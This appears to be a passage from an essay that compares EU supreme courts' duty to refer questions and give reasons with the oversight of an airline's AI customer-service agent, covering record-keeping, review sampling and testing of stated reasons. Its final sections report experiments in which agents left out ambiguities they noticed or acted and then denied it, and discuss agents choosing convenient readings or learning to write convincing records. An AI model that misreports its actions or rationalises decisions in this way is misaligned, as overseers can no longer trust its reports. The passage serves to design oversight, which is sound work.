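The Court of Justice accepted that supreme courts may filter their cases. But refusing permission to appeal ends the case, so a lower court's reading of EU law could stand even though the question should have been referred. The supreme court must therefore check whether it has a duty to refer before it refuses permission, and must give reasons if it doesn't refer.

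Customer-service systems have many filters like this. An airline might have a simple program that recognizes a request to change a basic economy ticket, sends a standard refusal and closes the conversation. The upgrade question would then never reach the agent that has the referral instructions. Any component that can end a case needs to make the check or pass the case to one that does.

### What human rights law requires

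The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, also reviews unexplained refusals to refer, under the right to a fair hearing in the European Convention on Human Rights. Its registry's summary, *The obligation to give reasons for a refusal*, starts from the principle that nobody has a right to a reference as such. A refusal breaches the Convention only if it is arbitrary, for instance because the refusing court gave no proper reasons.

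The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Dhahbi v. Italy* (2014) concerned a Tunisian worker whom Italy had denied a family allowance because of his nationality. He asked Italy's Court of Cassation to refer a question about an agreement between the EU and Tunisia, but the court's judgment didn't mention the request. The Italian Government said the court had found the agreement clear. The Strasbourg judges found a violation because they couldn't tell whether the court had done so, had thought the question irrelevant or had ignored it.

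In *Baydar v. the Netherlands* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a summary dismissal by the Dutch Supreme Court, although the applicant had requested a reference. The Dutch Council of State relied on this judgment in *Remling*.

The standard has since become stricter. In *Case of Gondert v. Germany* (2025), a retired law firm partner had claimed that the firm's pension scheme discriminated by age, and had asked Germany's Federal Court of Justice to refer four questions. That court refused permission to appeal and added only that it had "also examined the question of an obligation to refer". The European Court of Human Rights held that the German court should at least have indicated which *CILFIT* exception it was applying.

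This standard is still narrower than the one in *Remling*. It protects litigants from arbitrary treatment, so only those who made a precise request and explained why a reference was necessary can expect an answer. The EU duty protects the uniformity of the law, which is harmed even if no one complains.

An airline has both concerns, and one document may not serve both. The passenger needs a plain explanation of the refusal and how to challenge it. The policy owner needs to see which interpretation the agent chose, including when it granted a passenger's request and nobody complained.

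### Sanctions, and who can use them

In *Köbler* (2003), the Court of Justice held that a state may have to compensate people harmed when its court of last instance infringes EU law. The infringement must be manifest, and a failure to refer is one factor in deciding whether it is. Gerhard Köbler, an Austrian professor, had been refused a salary supplement. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court withdrew its reference in his case and then misread EU law. The Court of Justice did not consider the error manifest, so Austria did not have to compensate him.

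Hilpold calls this form of liability more "a compelling academic construct" than an effective remedy. In *Dhahbi*, however, the Italian Government argued that the applicant should have sued for damages and that Italian courts routinely examined such claims. The Strasbourg court rejected the objection because the government had raised it too late, and so did not examine how well the remedy worked.

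The European Commission can also take a member state to the Court of Justice over a national court's failure to refer. In *Commission v France* (2018), France's Conseil d'État had departed from an earlier EU ruling on British taxation of dividends because it considered the French system different. The Court held that the Conseil d'État should have referred the question first, since it couldn't be sure its reasoning would be equally obvious to the Court of Justice. It was the first time the Court had found a state in breach because a supreme court failed to refer. A litigant cannot bring such a case, and the Commission has seldom wanted to confront national supreme courts.

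A third way to challenge a refusal to refer is to complain to a national constitutional court. Germany's constitution guarantees everyone their "lawful judge", which in matters of EU law can include the Court of Justice, so a litigant can argue that the refusal denied them that judge. Gondert made this complaint, but more than two years after the refusal, the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear it and gave no reasons. It did the same in January 2023 to the applicant in *De Simone v. Germany*. The human rights court allows constitutional courts to give no reasons, even though this can leave a litigant with two unexplained refusals.

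Slovenia's Constitutional Court was more demanding. In March 2022 it required the Supreme Court to explain refusals to refer so that the Constitutional Court could check them. The Supreme Court's doubts about that decision led to the reference in *KUBERA*.

Even a successful complaint may change little for the complainant. Gondert had claimed at least £552,000 in pension payments. The human rights court awarded him €3,000 for the unfair procedure and €2,000 for costs. It does not decide whether a national court misread EU law. Dhahbi could not appeal directly to the Court of Justice, as the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Case Watch* points out, so he had to go to Strasbourg.

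An airline can do much better by reopening the passenger's case, searching its transcripts for everyone else with the same question and correcting the harmful decisions. Passengers who benefited from a generous misreading should normally keep the benefit, since the mistake was the airline's. Damages and embarrassment may make a judge more careful, but they don't deter a copy of a model, so after a missed referral the airline should change what the agent can do, for example by making referral mandatory for that type of action or blocking the action in software.

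### Whether reasons change decisions

Lawyers disagree about what *Remling* will achieve. Courthouse News' *EU court raises the bar for avoiding referrals* collected reactions on the day of the judgment. Guillermo Íñiguez of Yale Law School expected the ruling to help litigants understand refusals better and, in some countries, perhaps challenge them. Ellen Gelok, the Moroccan applicant's lawyer, thought it would end the use of standard texts that ignore the facts of a case.

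*The Duty to State Reasons after Remling (C-767/23)* is more sceptical. It predicts that courts will explain their refusals better but won't refuse less often, because the exceptions remain the same and the Court did not define how specific "specific and concrete" reasons must be. Hilpold sees a particular loophole in the exception for irrelevant questions. The national court decides what is relevant to its own case and needs to explain this only briefly, so this is the obvious exception for a court that wants to avoid a reference.

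The commentators disagree about whether the Court was strict. Its Advocate General in *Remling*, Tamara Ćapeta, would have accepted summary reasons that did not name an exception, as long as the parties could understand why there was no reference. Hilpold therefore considers the Court stricter than Ćapeta. *The Duty to State Reasons* presents Ćapeta as more demanding, because she wanted an intelligible explanation and not merely a label. Both descriptions are defensible, since Ćapeta cared more than the Court about whether the reader could follow the decision and less about whether it stated the reasons.

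*Obligation to Refer or to State Reasons for Non-Referral*, a commentary on *KUBERA*, warns that a rigorous duty of this kind threatens effective decision-making in the highest courts. Dutch lawyers had a similar argument in April 2026, after their Supreme Court ruled without giving reasons that Rabobank was not liable in a case one critic called fundamental. The cassation lawyer Laura van Gardingen told NL Times (2026) that reasons help people accept a result, but that the court's capacity is limited.

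These are mostly predictions, and it's too early to know whether courts will refer more often. I suspect the sceptics are right about judges who are determined not to refer. The duty is more likely to affect a judge who hasn't thought about the question, because trying to write down why everyone would agree may show the judge that some wouldn't.

With agents, the work falls on the reader. A model can write 9,390 explanations in an afternoon, all specific and fluent, and the airline then has to find people to check them. Formulaic reasons are also harder to recognize when each is worded differently. The record therefore has to consist of claims that a reviewer, or ordinary software, can compare with something else.

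### A record for the airline's agent

The agent should write a record when it, the passenger or a colleague has identified a second reading of the policy that would change the outcome, but the agent decides the case without asking the policy owner. It should also write one when it relies on a ruling that doesn't cover exactly the same question. If it recorded every routine refusal, the useful records would be hard to find.

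The table contains two invented records, both written by agents that considered the answer obvious.

| Field | Passenger wants to leave an hour later | Passenger wants to upgrade and then change flights |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is a move of one hour a "change"? | Does the ban on changes still apply after an upgrade? |
| Text | The ban on changes to basic economy flights | The same ban, and the rule on cabin changes |
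| Exception relied on | Obvious | Obvious |
| Rival reading | Only a move to another day is a change | The ban depends on the original ticket |
| Why the agent rejected it | The passenger would be on a different flight, and the ban has no exception for short moves | The passenger will hold an economy ticket |
| Why the owner would find the answer obvious | An unwritten exception for short moves would defeat much of the ban | The passenger is paying the economy price |
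| Past decisions found | 31 refusals, no approvals | 40 approvals, 25 refusals |
| Action | Refused the change | Sold the upgrade and moved the flight |

The first record is sound. A reviewer can check the clause and the 31 decisions, and the explanation deals with the passenger's actual argument.

The second fails in three places. Its reason for rejecting the rival reading only restates the agent's preferred reading. It leaves out the words "without changing the flights", which are the best argument against that preferred reading. And the answer can't be obvious to everyone if agents have decided the question both ways 65 times. Software could catch this last fault before the agent acts by blocking the "obvious" exception whenever the search finds conflicting decisions.

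The agent must save the record, including the time and the policy version, before it changes the booking. If the airline has already run its multi-model check on the same question, the agent can cite the stored result instead of writing new reasons. The condition in *Remling* should apply here too, so the stored entry must itself contain the reasons why no referral was necessary. An entry marked only "clear" is not enough because it contains no reasons for later agents to adopt.

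### How many cases to check

Reviewers can't find every missed referral from records alone, because an agent that never notices a second reading of a policy won't record its decision not to refer. They therefore need a random sample of all the cases the agent didn't refer, including those without records.

Suppose a share *r* of the cases an agent decided not to refer should have gone to the policy owner. The probability that a random sample of *n* unreferred cases includes at least one of these mistakes is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, *n* must be about 3/*r*.

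| Share the agent should have referred | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance of finding one in a sample of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | Almost 100% |
| 2% | 149 | 98% |
| 1% | 299 | 87% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 18% |

If the airline has 10,000 unreferred cases a month and staff read 2% of them, the last column applies. They will probably notice an error rate of 1% but overlook one of 0.1%. Reading 299 cases a month instead would take about 15 hours at three minutes per case.

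These figures assume that reviewers recognize every missed referral they read. If they recognize only four in five, the sample needed to detect a 1% error rate rises from 299 to 373. Reviewers who find one error also learn little about how many there are. Six missed referrals in a sample of 300 would suggest a rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

The airline can save time by sampling cases with records separately. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 cases have records, and 40 of those should have been referred, as should 60 of the other 9,600. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed referral, the airline would need to check 29 cases with records or 478 without. It should still sample the cases without records, even though each check is less likely to find an error, because they contain most of the errors and no one else will find them.

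Random sampling soon catches a misreading that agents repeat in hundreds of cases, but it will almost certainly miss a single wrongly deleted file. The airline should therefore review every irreversible action that involves a doubtful reading, preferably before the agent takes it.

Reviewers should first read the policy and the facts without the agent's record and write down whether they would have asked for a ruling. Otherwise a fluent explanation in the record may persuade them that no ruling was needed. Two reviewers should do this independently for at least some cases, because a person who finds a clause clear tends to overestimate how many others would agree. Where they disagree, the question goes to the policy owner.

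The owner may then rule that the agent read the policy correctly. If the text supported two readings, the airline should still count the case as a missed referral, because an agent that guessed right on this clause may guess wrong on the next.

### When the stated reason isn't the real one

A record is useful only if it bears some relation to how the agent decided, and even courts give reasons that may not be the real ones. In *Gondert*, the German Government told the European Court of Human Rights that the Federal Court of Justice had considered the four questions irrelevant. That court found nothing in the Federal Court's decision to suggest this. The government's explanation may have been true, or its lawyers may have picked the most convenient exception seven years later.

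Experiments published in 2026 give reason to distrust agents' accounts as well. In those by Stoisser and colleagues, an agent often failed to mention an ambiguity it had noticed. In those by Liu and colleagues, a few agents acted and then claimed that they had not.

Both results concern what agents left out or misreported. They don't show whether an agent's stated reason actually produced its decision, which is harder to establish. An agent could choose a reading because it lets the task continue, then write a respectable argument from the text that doesn't reveal that motive.

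The airline can test a stated reason by removing it. Suppose an agent writes that it refused a change because the website says basic economy tickets "cannot be changed after purchase". The airline replays the conversation in a simulated booking system, 20 times with that sentence on the website and 20 times without. If the agent refuses 19 times with the sentence and 18 times without it, the sentence probably had little influence. This doesn't prove that the agent misreported its reasons, since the policy's wording might have been enough for a refusal. But if the agent's decisions rarely change when the airline removes its stated reasons, reviewers should stop relying on its explanations and judge only the facts, the text and the action.

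The airline can use the same method to look for reasons the agent doesn't mention, by replaying a case with a friendlier passenger, a more expensive ticket or a referral tool that answers instantly. If the agent calls the ban clear when the owner takes a day to reply but doubtful when the owner replies at once, convenience is affecting its judgment of clarity, even if it recorded a different reason.

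If the airline uses the records in training, rewarding those that reviewers find convincing could teach an agent to write convincing records even for cases it should have referred. Rewarding good-sounding questions backfired in a similar way for Deng and colleagues. It is safer to reward the agent for referring the cases that reviewers would have referred without seeing its explanation.
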